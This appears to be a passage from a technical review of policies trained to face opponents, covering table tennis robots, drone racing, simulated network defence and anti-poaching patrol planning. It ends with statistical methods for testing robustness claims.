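| Player | Singles ranking | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's | 5 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Kihara | Women's | 13 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Shiomi | Women's | 32 | No | 5 of 6 |
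| Nagao | Women's | 195 | No | 3 of 3 |
| Ryuzaki | Men's | 99 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Okano | Men's | 179 | No | 2 of 2 |
| Igarashi | Men's | 211 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Ono | Men's | 296 | No | 0 of 3 |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. It won about as often with outside umpires (7 of 10) as without them (10 of 14), so the matches without them do not seem to have inflated its overall record. Its results differed more by the opponent's sex, with 13 wins in 14 matches against women and 4 in 10 against men.

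After losing to Ace, Olympic silver medalist Hirano said she thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defense. Sony AI's measurements show that Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not match their highest spin. These observations suggest that Ace lost mainly to shots near the limit of its physical ability, but the cause remains uncertain because Sony AI does not report how Ace lost individual points.

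The players were also facing Ace for the first time, apart from Shiomi's second session. The DeepMind matches suggest that skilled players may need a game or two to find a robot's weaknesses. If Sony AI's table lists the matches in order, Ryuzaki fits this pattern, having lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and won the next two. Kihara lost all three of her matches but scored 4 points, then 8, then 22. But Igarashi won his first match and lost his second. A longer series against the same players would show whether Ace keeps its advantage once they know how it plays.

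Between the two sets of matches, Sony AI roughly doubled the size of the policy network and added a reward that encouraged the robot to move into position early. The team also made the robot's moving parts more than 4 kilograms lighter, made two motors stronger, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. They improved the simulator's models of how the ball flies and how it bounces off the table and racket. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from better physics and how much from harder practice shots. Both relied on the matches against strong players, which supplied shots to practice on and measurements for correcting the simulator.

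The work on serves shows the effect of one change more clearly. Sony AI searches for good serves in simulation and then tries them on the robot. For the 2025 matches, it simulated the same ball toss every time, and many of the serves failed on the robot. For the 2026 matches, it varied the toss in simulation, and far fewer serves failed. This use of domain randomization on a single movement gave Ace more serves to choose from against its opponents.

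### Humanoid table tennis

Humanoid robots have to keep their balance while they swing, and early work focused on sustaining a rally. *HITTER* (2025) reports rallies of up to 106 consecutive shots between a humanoid and people. A rally of that length requires both players to keep the ball in play, so it is better evidence of the robot's control than of its ability to win.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, trained a Unitree G1 against an opponent that also tried to win. They separated the skill of hitting a target from the choice of target, and trained the robot in three stages:

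1. The robot learns to send simulated balls to chosen points on the table.
2. Two simulated robots rally with each other, still aiming at random targets. This gives the learner practice with the kind of balls that a rally produces.
3. The hitting skills stay fixed while a second policy learns which of nine target areas to choose. It earns 1 point for winning a rally and loses 1 for losing it, with small bonuses for legal and accurate returns.

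In the third stage, the policy trained first against an opponent that followed a simple rule, such as always aiming for the center, and then against an earlier copy of itself. The policy was not explicitly rewarded for moving the opponent around the table, but it learned to aim away from where the opponent stood and away from its own previous target.

All the simulated players used the same hitting skills, so the comparison isolates the value of the tactics. The learned policy won 89 percent of points against a player who always aimed for the center, 82 percent against one who aimed at random, and 73 percent against one who always aimed for the area farthest from the opponent. All three players followed fixed rules, and nobody trained an opponent to beat the finished policy, so these figures do not measure how exploitable it is.

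The physical robot won all three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. External tracking systems supplied the positions of the ball and the player. The researchers did not repeat the games with the simpler targeting rules, so the scores do not show whether the learned tactics helped. The player scored more points in each successive game, which may reflect learning or chance. A stronger player might have used heavy spin, which the robot's model of ball flight leaves out.

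The second training stage provides separate evidence that practicing against another player helps. Dong and colleagues gave two copies of the first-stage policy the same amount of extra training, one on balls from rallies and the other on more of the original balls. In simulated rallies, the copy trained on rally balls placed its shots more accurately and made more legal returns. An opponent can therefore help in training even before it has any tactics, because it produces more realistic shots.

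Table tennis debuted at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* that twelve teams competed with the same full-size humanoid, so the results depended mostly on each team's software. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong's team, SMASH, 2–0 in the final.

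That account doesn't identify the opponents the finalists trained against, but it describes some of how teams prepared for the hardware. The University of Science and Technology of China varied friction and perception errors in simulation. The Hong Kong team trained a model of movement on data from human players. Balls that landed close to the net were among the hardest for the robots, because a humanoid that reaches too far can hit the table or fall. An opponent can aim there on purpose, much as people hit underspin to the DeepMind robot.

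Ace has beaten much stronger opponents than these humanoids have, but its body was designed for the sport. The comparison therefore does not show that training on recorded shots works better than self-play.

### Drone races between trained policies

Pasumarti and colleagues trained two simulated drones together, each learning to beat the other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one from behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. Crashes and abrupt commands incurred small penalties. The reward therefore came mostly from racing results.

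The team varied the simulator's physics at random instead of fitting it closely to the hardware, and transferred the policies zero-shot to 32-gram quadrotors. A motion-capture system gave each drone its own position and its rival's. The opponents on the real track were three other policies from the same study:

- one trained alone and rewarded for progress toward the next gate
- one trained alone with the competitive policy's rewards
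- one trained with a rival and rewarded for progress and overtaking.

In simulation, the competitive policy won 91 percent of its races on average over four track layouts. On the simpler track without obstacles, it won all 50 races against the policy trained alone for progress, and on the harder track it won 42 of 50.

The policy also learned tactics. On the harder track, it reached 9.9 meters per second against an active rival but only 8.7 after the rival had crashed, when it no longer needed to take risks. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the gate's frame.

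The real races were much less conclusive, with only three for each pair of policies. On the simpler track, the competitive policy did better than the progress-trained policy in their direct races, but both had the same average win rate over all opponents. The competitive policy drew all three races against the erratic rival described earlier, which was trained for progress and overtaking, while the other policies beat that rival consistently. Without those races, the competitive policy would have had the higher average. On the harder track, the competitive policy won two of three races against the progress-trained policy and drew the third after a collision.

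### Whether competition improved transfer

Pasumarti and colleagues also claim that competition makes policies transfer better. Their main evidence is that average speed in simulation and on the real track differed by 0.43 meters per second for the competitive policy and 0.76 for the progress-trained policy. The competitive policy also crashed less often on the hardware, although neither policy had crashed in simulation.

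The two policies differ both in their rewards and in whether they trained with a rival, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The study includes policies trained under all four combinations, but it reports the speed gap for only two.

| Reward | Trained alone | Trained with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the next gate | 0.76 m/s | Not reported |
| Passing gates and leading | Not reported | 0.43 m/s |

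The top-right policy trained with a rival and still transferred badly, so competition alone is not enough for good transfer. Its reward combined progress with overtaking, and Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that balancing the two made training harder.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the simpler track with obstacles. The policy trained alone, with the same reward for passing gates and leading as the competitive policy, completed 98 percent of its simulated runs there. Pasumarti and colleagues report that only the competitive policy completed this track on hardware. If they also flew the policy trained alone on the real track, the presence of a rival in training is the most likely reason for the difference. They describe the hardware result only qualitatively and do not give the number of attempts.

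The progress-trained policy also failed with obstacles on the real track, but this isn't evidence about transfer because it had failed every simulated run. Its reward discouraged flying away from a gate, which it had to do to get around the obstacles.

Competition could improve transfer by making each drone fly through a wider range of situations. A rival that blocks a gate or forces a late turn acts somewhat like a disturbance in adversarial training. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave it to future work. Measuring the speed gap for the two missing policies, with several training runs of each, would test it more directly.

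### Racing against human pilots

Autonomous drones first beat champion-level human pilots in 2022. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) describes a 2022 event in Zurich where three of the world's best pilots raced against autonomous drones from the University of Zurich. The drones had significantly faster lap times than the pilots when the drones relied on motion capture.

The best-known of these systems, Swift, flew a drone using onboard sensors and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Before the races, its developers used motion capture to measure the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position. Swift won several head-to-head races and set the fastest time on the track. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2023.

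Later teams tried to race without measuring equipment in the arena. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that its drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with this equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The difference in pilots may account for some of the gap in results.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *Science Robotics* published the study on October 14, 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The article also describes the drone as flying without a preloaded map, but the drone relies on known gate locations to work out its position.

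The team trained the drone's policies to complete the track as fast as possible, without opponents. Each policy received an estimate of the drone's position and motion and commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second. To prepare the policies for errors in the simulated physics, the team varied most of the simulator's parameters by 40 to 50 percent. In the drone's fastest lap, some of the measured forces and motor speeds differed from the basic model by more than 30 percent, and the policy still completed the track.

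The drone faced a former or current world champion in each of three knockout heats:

| Heat | Drone's time | Human's time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | 17.18 s | None recorded |
| Semifinal | 16.59 s | None recorded |
| Final | None recorded | None recorded |

Bahnam and colleagues credit the drone with winning all three heats, but the published results do not show how the organizers decided the final. The drone was clearly faster than the pilots in other heats, whose two best times after the quarterfinals were 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. It could not detect other drones, so it flew the same race it would have flown alone.

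When four autonomous drones raced at once, the Delft drone was more than twice as fast as the slowest and had to overtake, but it flew into another team's drone and finished third. Its sensing and training had both left out its opponents, so a faster policy would not have prevented the collision.

The drone's other crashes mostly had physical causes. The policy that won the solo time trial completed five of seven flights and crashed on the other two when hard maneuvers exceeded the range of the drone's accelerometer. The team then substituted accelerations predicted by a model whenever the sensor reached its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. Electrical interference also corrupted the camera's images. The drone completed the track with half its images corrupted, but crashed on one flight with 75 percent corrupted and on another when the camera failed completely.

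Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates did not predict real crash rates well. Bahnam and colleagues explain that the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision.

### Whether physics or opponents caused the losses

The failures with known causes fall into both categories, and several of them needed a physical limit and an opponent who exploited it.

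| System | Physical limits and sensor errors | Part played by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's robot | Poor detection of spin, paddle kept away from the table | Hit underspin and low balls |
| Humanoids in Beijing | Limited reach | Could aim close to the net |
| Competitive drone policy | None identified in the three draws | Flew erratically |
| Delft drone | Accelerometer limit, camera interference | Was in the drone's path |

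KlaskTron's failures were physical, as it often missed the ball by about a centimeter. The two clearest failures caused by opponents come from drone racing, and in both the opponent was slower or less capable than the policy that lost. Each opponent created a situation that the losing policy had never practiced, although it had not trained to exploit that policy.

The closest thing to a pursuit-evasion test on hardware is the experiment described earlier in which a Go2 robot played a person at attacking and defending a field. The robot lost 6 of 20 trials when it used the same safety filter as in training. Three of those losses were safety violations, and in the other three the person outplayed it. The person may also have provoked some of the violations, so even this count does not completely separate the two causes.

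Table tennis offers a better way to separate them, because engineers can replay a recorded ball in the simulator. The DeepMind robot's rally policies landed about 67 percent of balls on the table in simulation and 43 percent in matches, weighting each policy by how often the robot used it against people. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the drop both to errors in the simulation and to more difficult shots from competitive players. Replaying the match balls in the simulator would divide the drop into two parts:

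$$R_{\text{sim}}^{\text{training}}-R_{\text{real}}^{\text{match}}=\underbrace{\big(R_{\text{sim}}^{\text{training}}-R_{\text{sim}}^{\text{match}}\big)}_{\text{harder shots}}+\underbrace{\big(R_{\text{sim}}^{\text{match}}-R_{\text{real}}^{\text{match}}\big)}_{\text{errors in the simulation}}.$$

Here R is the share of balls that the robot lands. The subscript shows whether the robot played in simulation or on hardware, and the superscript shows which balls it faced. If the policies landed 60 percent of the match balls in simulation, harder shots would account for 7 of the 24 percentage points and errors in the simulation for 17. If they landed only 45 percent, harder shots would account for 22 points, and the team would gain more from training the policies on those shots than from improving the simulated physics.

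The part due to simulation errors would still depend on which shots the opponents chose. Replay is also less informative in a race, because a recorded rival doesn't react to what the drone does.

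## Network defence and anti-poaching patrols

Anyone who trains a policy for network defence or anti-poaching patrols has to rely on a model of what intruders or poachers want and can do. There are few chances to check that model, because these opponents don't take part in test matches or follow agreed rules.

### What a network simulator leaves out

A network-defense policy reads security alerts from a network's computers, called hosts, and responds with actions such as isolating a host or restoring it from a clean copy. Its reward falls when an intruder gains more access, and usually also when a response interrupts legitimate work. Mistakes early in training would disrupt a real network, so researchers train policies in simulators.

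*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. The table summarizes the main simplifications the paper describes.

| | Typical simulator | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| State | A few bits per host, sometimes revealing whether an intruder controls it | Up to a terabyte on one workstation, visible to the defender only through logs and alerts |
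| Timing | Attacker and defender take turns | Both act at any time, and a response may take minutes |
| Actions | A short list of general commands | Many specific commands, some of which fail |
| Users | Simple scripts | Varied work that sets off false alarms |
| Attackers | A few fixed strategies | People who adapt |

*Emulation* is more realistic because virtual machines run the real software, though scripts usually take the place of users and attackers. The last step is a live network with real people on both sides. Each step toward realism makes training slower. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) mentions an emulated network where one episode took 20 to 30 minutes. A million such episodes, run one after another, would take roughly 40 to 60 years.

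### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

CybORG is a widely used network simulator, and the CAGE challenges are public competitions to build defenders for it. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version in which an intruder starts among a factory's office computers and tries to reach the server that keeps production running.

The second challenge, CAGE 2, used two active attackers with fixed strategies. B-line starts with information about the network and goes straight for the critical server. Meander has to explore, and takes over each part of the network before moving on. A perfect defense scores 0, and doing nothing scores about −3,112. Wolk and colleagues took second place with −57, using a group of policies that vote on each action.

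They then changed the network without retraining the policies.

| Change to the network | Score of the second-place defender |
|---|---|
| None | −57 |
| Four user computers trade places | −166 |
| Two servers trade places | −172 |
| Attackers get extra routes to the servers | −71 |

The two swaps did not make the network harder to defend, and a simple rule that restores any suspicious host scored about the same as before. The learned policies did worse because each input referred to one particular host. For instance, they had learned which decoy service to place on each machine, but a decoy made for one operating system doesn't work on another.

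Wolk and colleagues also tested a less efficient attacker, which followed Meander's strategy but wasted turns breaking into hosts it already held. The simple rule did better against this attacker than against Meander, but five of the six learned defenders did worse. The second-place defender's average score in the longest games dropped from −19 to −27. The weaker attacker was harder for most of the learned defenders because it behaved in an unfamiliar way, like the erratic drone that made a better racer crash.

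Training against more attackers helps somewhat. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained against both CAGE 2 attackers did slightly better against Meander than one trained only against Meander. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) goes further by applying double oracle, using reinforcement learning to approximate best responses.

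### Tests on emulated networks

Results from moving policies to emulated networks vary widely. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that policies trained in CybORG's simulator originally succeeded 66 percent of the time on the matching emulator. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) reports full transfer, but its simulator was generated from the same emulated network used for testing.

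Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran a larger test on 37 virtual machines at a Swedish defense research facility. An automated tool attacked the network in 134 two-hour episodes. The defender could shut down a host or cut it off from other parts of the network. One version of the attacker took the fastest path to a payroll server, and the other explored more widely.

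The researchers trained two policies in simulation, and for one of them they added false alarms and missed detections at a rate of 1 percent. Five people with experience in log analysis also tried the task. The table gives the average penalty for damage and outages when simulated users were active; lower is better.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
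| Responds to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Policy trained without errors in its alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Policy trained with errors in its alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Adding errors to the simulated alerts cut the policy's penalty by 56 percent against the direct attacker and 40 percent against the exploring one. The real false-alarm rate was about 3.3 percent, so training with a higher false-alarm rate might have helped more. Against the direct attacker, the better policy allowed less damage than the people, but its penalty for outages was five times theirs. Doing nothing had an even lower penalty because this attacker captured few valuable machines.

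The attacker's strategy affected costs more than any other factor the researchers varied. Removing some hosts made no significant difference, partly because these policies identify hosts by type and connections instead of by name. The change was also mild, since the removed hosts were not on the direct attacker's path.

The experiment also exposed problems that the simulator left out. At first, the simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. At another point, the attack tool malfunctioned, and the researchers credited their defenders with stopping the attacks. They discovered the fault only by comparing the results with those of the defender that does nothing.

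Du and Kiekintveld trained directly on an emulated network of eight hosts, which avoided the step from simulator to emulator. Three days of training on eight copies of the network allow at most about 4,100 episodes, so their method learns a model of the network from recorded play and trains the policy mostly inside that model. Against a cautious attacker that withdraws when it suspects a decoy, the finished policy's average loss was 48, compared with 102 and 118 for two standard algorithms. Both attackers in the study followed scripts, and the policy faced the same two in training and testing, so the result shows faster learning on realistic software but doesn't test the policy against opponents that differ from those in training.

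None of these experiments used a live network with real users and intruders. Du and Kiekintveld use "operational network" to mean their emulated network. A British defense program came somewhat closer by moving a defender from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this transfer had some success after a great deal of engineering.

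### Moving a policy between simulators

Simulators differ from one another as well as from real networks. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attacker policies in one simulator and ran them in others without retraining. A hand-built translation converted each simulator's states and actions into a common description based on the stages of an attack. In some tests, a neural network then adjusted the translated states so that those from the two simulators had similar distributions.

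| Help given to the policy | Success, similar simulator | Success, very different simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Translation only | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and learned alignment | 45.2% | 100% |

Translation alone was enough when the simulators were similar. When they were very different, the same input could mean different things in each, and the translated policy did almost nothing until the learned alignment corrected the mismatch. The columns come from different tasks, so the 100 percent doesn't show that transfer is easier between very different simulators. That figure also comes from only 20 episodes, compared with 1,500 for the similar simulator.

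The alignment network needs observations from the target simulator, which the researchers collected by taking random actions. Doing that on a live network would be risky. The transferred policies chose actions similar to those of a policy for an emulated network, but the researchers left full tests on the emulator for later.

### The game between rangers and poachers

In a *green security game*, rangers divide limited patrol time among areas of a park, and poachers choose where to set snares. Poachers may learn from earlier patrols, so this month's patrol can change where they go next month.

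Rangers' records are a poor guide to what poachers do. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that rangers remove only about 10 percent of snares, and notes that they rarely catch poachers. The records are also biased toward places that rangers visit. If two areas each contain 20 snares, and rangers find ten in the area they patrol often and two in the other, the first area will look five times as dangerous in the records.

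Xu and colleagues analyzed seven years of patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 138,000 GPS positions. In their monthly data, one extra unit of patrol effort (on a normalized scale) nearly tripled the odds of finding illegal activity that month, because rangers who search more find more. The same increase in the previous month was associated with odds about 15 percent lower, which suggests deterrence. More patrolling in neighboring areas was associated with more poaching the next month, so some poachers probably moved. The data come from ordinary patrols, so other causes remain possible.

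Their model gives the probability that poachers strike area i in month t as

$$p_i^{(t)}=\operatorname{logistic}\Big(z_i+\beta\,a_i^{(t-1)}+\eta\sum_{j\in N(i)}a_j^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Here z_i is how attractive area i is to poachers, a is patrol effort, and N(i) is the set of neighboring areas. β is negative because patrols deter poachers, and η is positive because patrols displace them to neighboring areas. The data are too sparse to determine every z_i, so the researchers give each one a range.

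### Computing a minimax-regret patrol

Their method, MIRROR, uses double oracle to find a minimax-regret policy over those ranges. It treats the choice as a zero-sum game in which "nature" picks the poachers' parameters to maximize the rangers' regret:

1. Start with a few patrol policies and one guess at the parameters.
2. Calculate the regret for every pairing, and find the equilibrium of the resulting table.
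3. Train a new patrol policy against nature's equilibrium mixture.
4. Search for the parameters that cause the most regret, while training a second patrol policy to show what return was possible under them.
5. Add the new policies and parameters to the table and repeat, for at most ten rounds.

A small invented example shows the result. The table gives the number of animals that survive, with the regret in parentheses.

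| | Poachers prefer the north | Poachers prefer the south |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol the north | 90 (0) | 60 (20) |
| Patrol the south | 50 (40) | 80 (0) |

If MIRROR starts with only the northern patrol, nature chooses poachers who prefer the south. The rangers respond by adding the southern patrol, and nature then adds poachers who prefer the north. At the equilibrium of the full table, rangers patrol the north two-thirds of the time, and their expected regret is 13.3 animals whichever area the poachers prefer. A maximin policy would split patrols evenly and guarantee an average of 70 surviving animals, compared with 66.7 for the minimax-regret policy, but its largest expected regret would be 20 animals.

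Xu and colleagues prove that the method approaches the minimax-regret solution if both training steps find exact best responses. Reinforcement learning often fails to find them, so they also train patrols on slightly altered parameters and add those patrols to the table.

In a simulator built from the Ugandan data, with 25 to 100 areas of one square kilometer each, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. The comparison included a version of the robust adversarial training described earlier. However, the regret calculation covered only the policies and parameters that had been collected, so the true maximum could be higher. The default deterrence coefficient in these tests was −5, while the values fitted to the park's data ranged from −0.04 to −0.31. The simulated poachers may therefore have been easier to deter than real ones, although the scales for patrol effort may also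 differ.

MIRROR also protects only against errors in the model's parameters, not in its form. For example, no value of z_i makes the formula describe a poacher who watches the rangers leave and goes the other way.

### Field use and field trials

MIRROR's results come only from simulation, but parks had already used related systems. Xu and colleagues write that by 2021 parks around the world had adopted predictive models, which estimate where poachers will strike. Parks had also used patrol planners based on game theory, such as PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), whose deployment its developers described in 2016. Xu and colleagues cite this work but give no trial results, so their paper offers no field evidence that either kind of system reduced poaching.

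Predictive models and patrol policies need different trials. To test a predictive model, rangers could spend equal time in areas rated high-risk and low-risk, without knowing the ratings, and compare how many snares they find. Finding more in the high-risk areas would support the model. To test a patrol policy, researchers would have to assign it to some areas and ordinary patrols to others, and track poaching or wildlife numbers for months. A successful policy should eventually reduce the number of snares. The areas would need to be far enough apart that poachers driven out of one don't turn up in another.

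### Why these opponents are hard to simulate

Engineers can reproduce much of a computer network by running the same software on virtual machines, whereas a robot's simulator has to approximate friction and motor delay. The larger uncertainty is about the intruder. Unlike a table tennis player, who wants to win the point, an intruder may want to steal data, interrupt a service or stay hidden for months. Intruders can also use a software flaw that nobody knew to include in the simulation, and Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude such flaws from their tests.

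An intruder's gain need not equal the defender's loss. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, the exploring attacker set off alerts on office computers even when it couldn't capture them. A real attacker who wanted to stop a company's work could set off such alerts deliberately so that the defender would shut down the machines.

Researchers also have fewer ways to correct a wrong model of these opponents. They can't hold practice matches with poachers, as the DeepMind team did with table tennis players, and snares that rangers miss never enter the data.

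## How much evidence a claim of robustness needs

Designers can measure how well a robot copes with opponents by having it play practice matches. The strength of that evidence depends on which opponents they chose, how many matches they ran and whether anyone tried to find the policy's weaknesses.

### A test protocol

A convincing test has six parts:

1. Freeze the policy as it will run in deployment, including its safety filter, its control rate and any randomness in its actions. If it adapts during play, freeze the rule by which it adapts.
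2. Name the class of adversary that the claim covers. This means stating what an opponent may control, what it knows about the policy, which rules it must follow and how long it may practice.
3. Test the policy in simulation and on hardware.
4. Include opponents withheld from training, such as people, scripted players and policies from separate training runs.
5. Train new attackers against the frozen policy, and measure their win rates in fresh games.
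6. Publish the result of every pairing, with counts of wins, losses, draws and crashes.

The full table matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. A robot that wins 90 percent of games against each of four scripted players and 20 percent against a trained attacker averages 76 percent. A win rate can also hide how the tester counted draws. Five wins, three draws and two losses give 50 percent if draws count as zero, 65 percent if they count as half a win, and 71 percent if the tester leaves them out.

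Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend writing detailed success criteria before the test and having someone else do the scoring. They watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called the run a failure and a third called it a success.

They also recommend matching the starting conditions and alternating between policies within a session, without telling the scorer which one is running. In their tests, one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but in none of 8 after a lab reorganization. If the 13 successes had been distributed randomly among the 28 runs, the chance of all of them falling in the first 20 would have been about 1 in 480. Testing a rival policy only after the reorganization would have made the comparison meaningless.

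The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute followed similar rules in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. For each starting arrangement of objects, the team ran every policy once, in random order. It ran 50 hardware trials and usually 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition.

In a competitive game, the human player should not know which policy the robot is running. The order in which players face the policies should vary, because people improve with practice and a fixed order would give the later policy a harder test.

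Repeated trials of one trained policy are evidence only about that policy, because the same method could produce a better or worse one in another training run. The TRI LBM Team notes that its statistics leave out this variation between training runs. To claim that competitive training beats solo training, for instance, researchers would have to train several policies with each method.

### What small samples allow

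An exact 95 percent confidence interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. At the lower limit, p_L, a robot would do this well or better only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper limit, p_U, it would do this badly or worse only 2.5 percent of the time. For k wins in n games, the limits satisfy

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

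If the robot wins every game, the upper limit is 100 percent and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.29 for three games.

| Successes | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | A clean sweep of a three-race drone series | 29% to 100% |
| 3 of 5 | Ace's 2025 matches against elite players | 15% to 95% |
| 1 of 10 | KlaskTron's games against one player | 0.3% to 45% |
| 10 of 10 | The S40 robot with a gameplay filter on irregular terrain | 69% to 100% |
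| 90 of 100 | The adversarially trained G1 humanoid on five terrains | 82% to 95% |

A drone could win three races out of three and still lose most races in a longer series. Ace's three wins in five are compatible with its being much better or much worse than elite players.

Some papers report Wilson intervals, which are usually narrower but do not guarantee 95 percent coverage in every case. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists them for ten trials, where one success gives an interval of 2 to 40 percent. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend either kind of interval when the observed rate is near 0 or 100 percent. The familiar "plus or minus" formula fails there, giving a margin of error of zero after three wins in three trials.

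Small samples are common in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands, 89 of which had real-robot experiments. Nineteen of those papers did not report how many trials were run. Among the 39 that gave a number per condition, the median was 15 trials and the most common number was 10.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than most of these papers ran. Gao and colleagues calculate that to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, a tester needs about 356 trials per policy if the success rates are 60 and 70 percent, and 93 if they are 50 and 70 percent. In the game between a Go2 robot and a person, the policy trained with its safety filter scored in 7 of 10 attacks and the best alternative in 5 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 65 percent of the time.

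Rare failures need long tests. To show that a failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a tester has to see n trials without a failure, where

$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge 299.$$

This limit is one-sided because only the upper end matters for the claim. At KlaskTron's average of 31 seconds a game, 299 games would take just over two and a half hours of play. A good policy can easily fail the test, since one with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester who plans in advance to allow one failure needs 473 trials.

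### Deciding when to stop

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that if a tester adds games because the result is close and then reruns an ordinary test, the test's limit on the chance of a false claim no longer holds. For example, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance from 5 to about 14 percent. The paper proposes a sequential test that allows repeated checks and needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

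Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend this approach to graded scores. Their test resembles a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with a wealth X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big[1+\xi\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big].$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the stake, which the tester sets before seeing the pair's results. If the new policy is no better, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so the tester can stop and claim an improvement once X reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, X would rise to 25.6 if the new policy succeeded and the old one failed in eight pairs in a row.

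On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. In table tennis, the score could be the share of points won in a game, which would distinguish an 11–9 win from an 11–2 win.

### Opponents that learn or choose

The exact intervals assume that trials are independent and that the chance of success is the same in each one. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) requires the random behavior of the policy, robot and environment to stay the same between runs. A rival robot with a frozen policy can nearly meet this condition, but a person who learns during the match does not.

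Suppose a robot has an 80 percent chance of winning each of its first five games against a player, but only a 20 percent chance in each of the next five because the player has found a weakness. It will win about five of the ten, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 81 percent for its win rate. But its chance of winning the eleventh game is probably 20 percent or lower. Testers should therefore report results by game number and continue the games until the player stops improving. Beginners and intermediate players did better against the DeepMind table tennis robot in their second game, so a one-game test would have overrated it.

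Repeated games against the same person also provide less evidence than the same number of games against different people. Ace's 24 matches in 2026 involved only eight players. If each player's result had been the same in every match, the 24 matches would have provided no more evidence than eight. When trials share an influence, such as the same opponent, Gao and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty at the level of the task, run or site.

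An attacker who can choose the conditions is a larger problem. Suppose a robot always beats 95 of 100 possible tactics and always loses to the other five. A tester who picks tactics at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing no losses in 20 games, but an opponent who discovers one of the five can win every game. The simulated ANYmal robot had this kind of weakness: it withstood standard pushes but not a learned attacker.

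Testing against several attackers helps only if each one plays enough games. If a robot wins 299 games spread evenly over ten attackers, its average failure rate is probably below 1 percent, but its failure rate against any one attacker could still be as high as 9.5 percent, because each played only about 30 games. Showing a rate below 1 percent against every attacker would take 299 wins in 299 games with each, or 2,990 games in all, and the result would still not cover attackers outside those ten.

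Choosing the attacker with the highest score overestimates that attacker's win rate. If ten attackers each have a true win rate of 50 percent and play 20 games, the best score will average about 67 percent. Estimating the chosen attacker's win rate from new games alone removes this bias.

### Separating the two mismatches

A tester can find out whether physics or opponents cause a robot's losses by running it against both familiar and new opponents, in simulation and in the real world. The table gives invented win rates for the four combinations.

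| | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated physics | 90% | 70% |
| Real physics | 80% | 40% |

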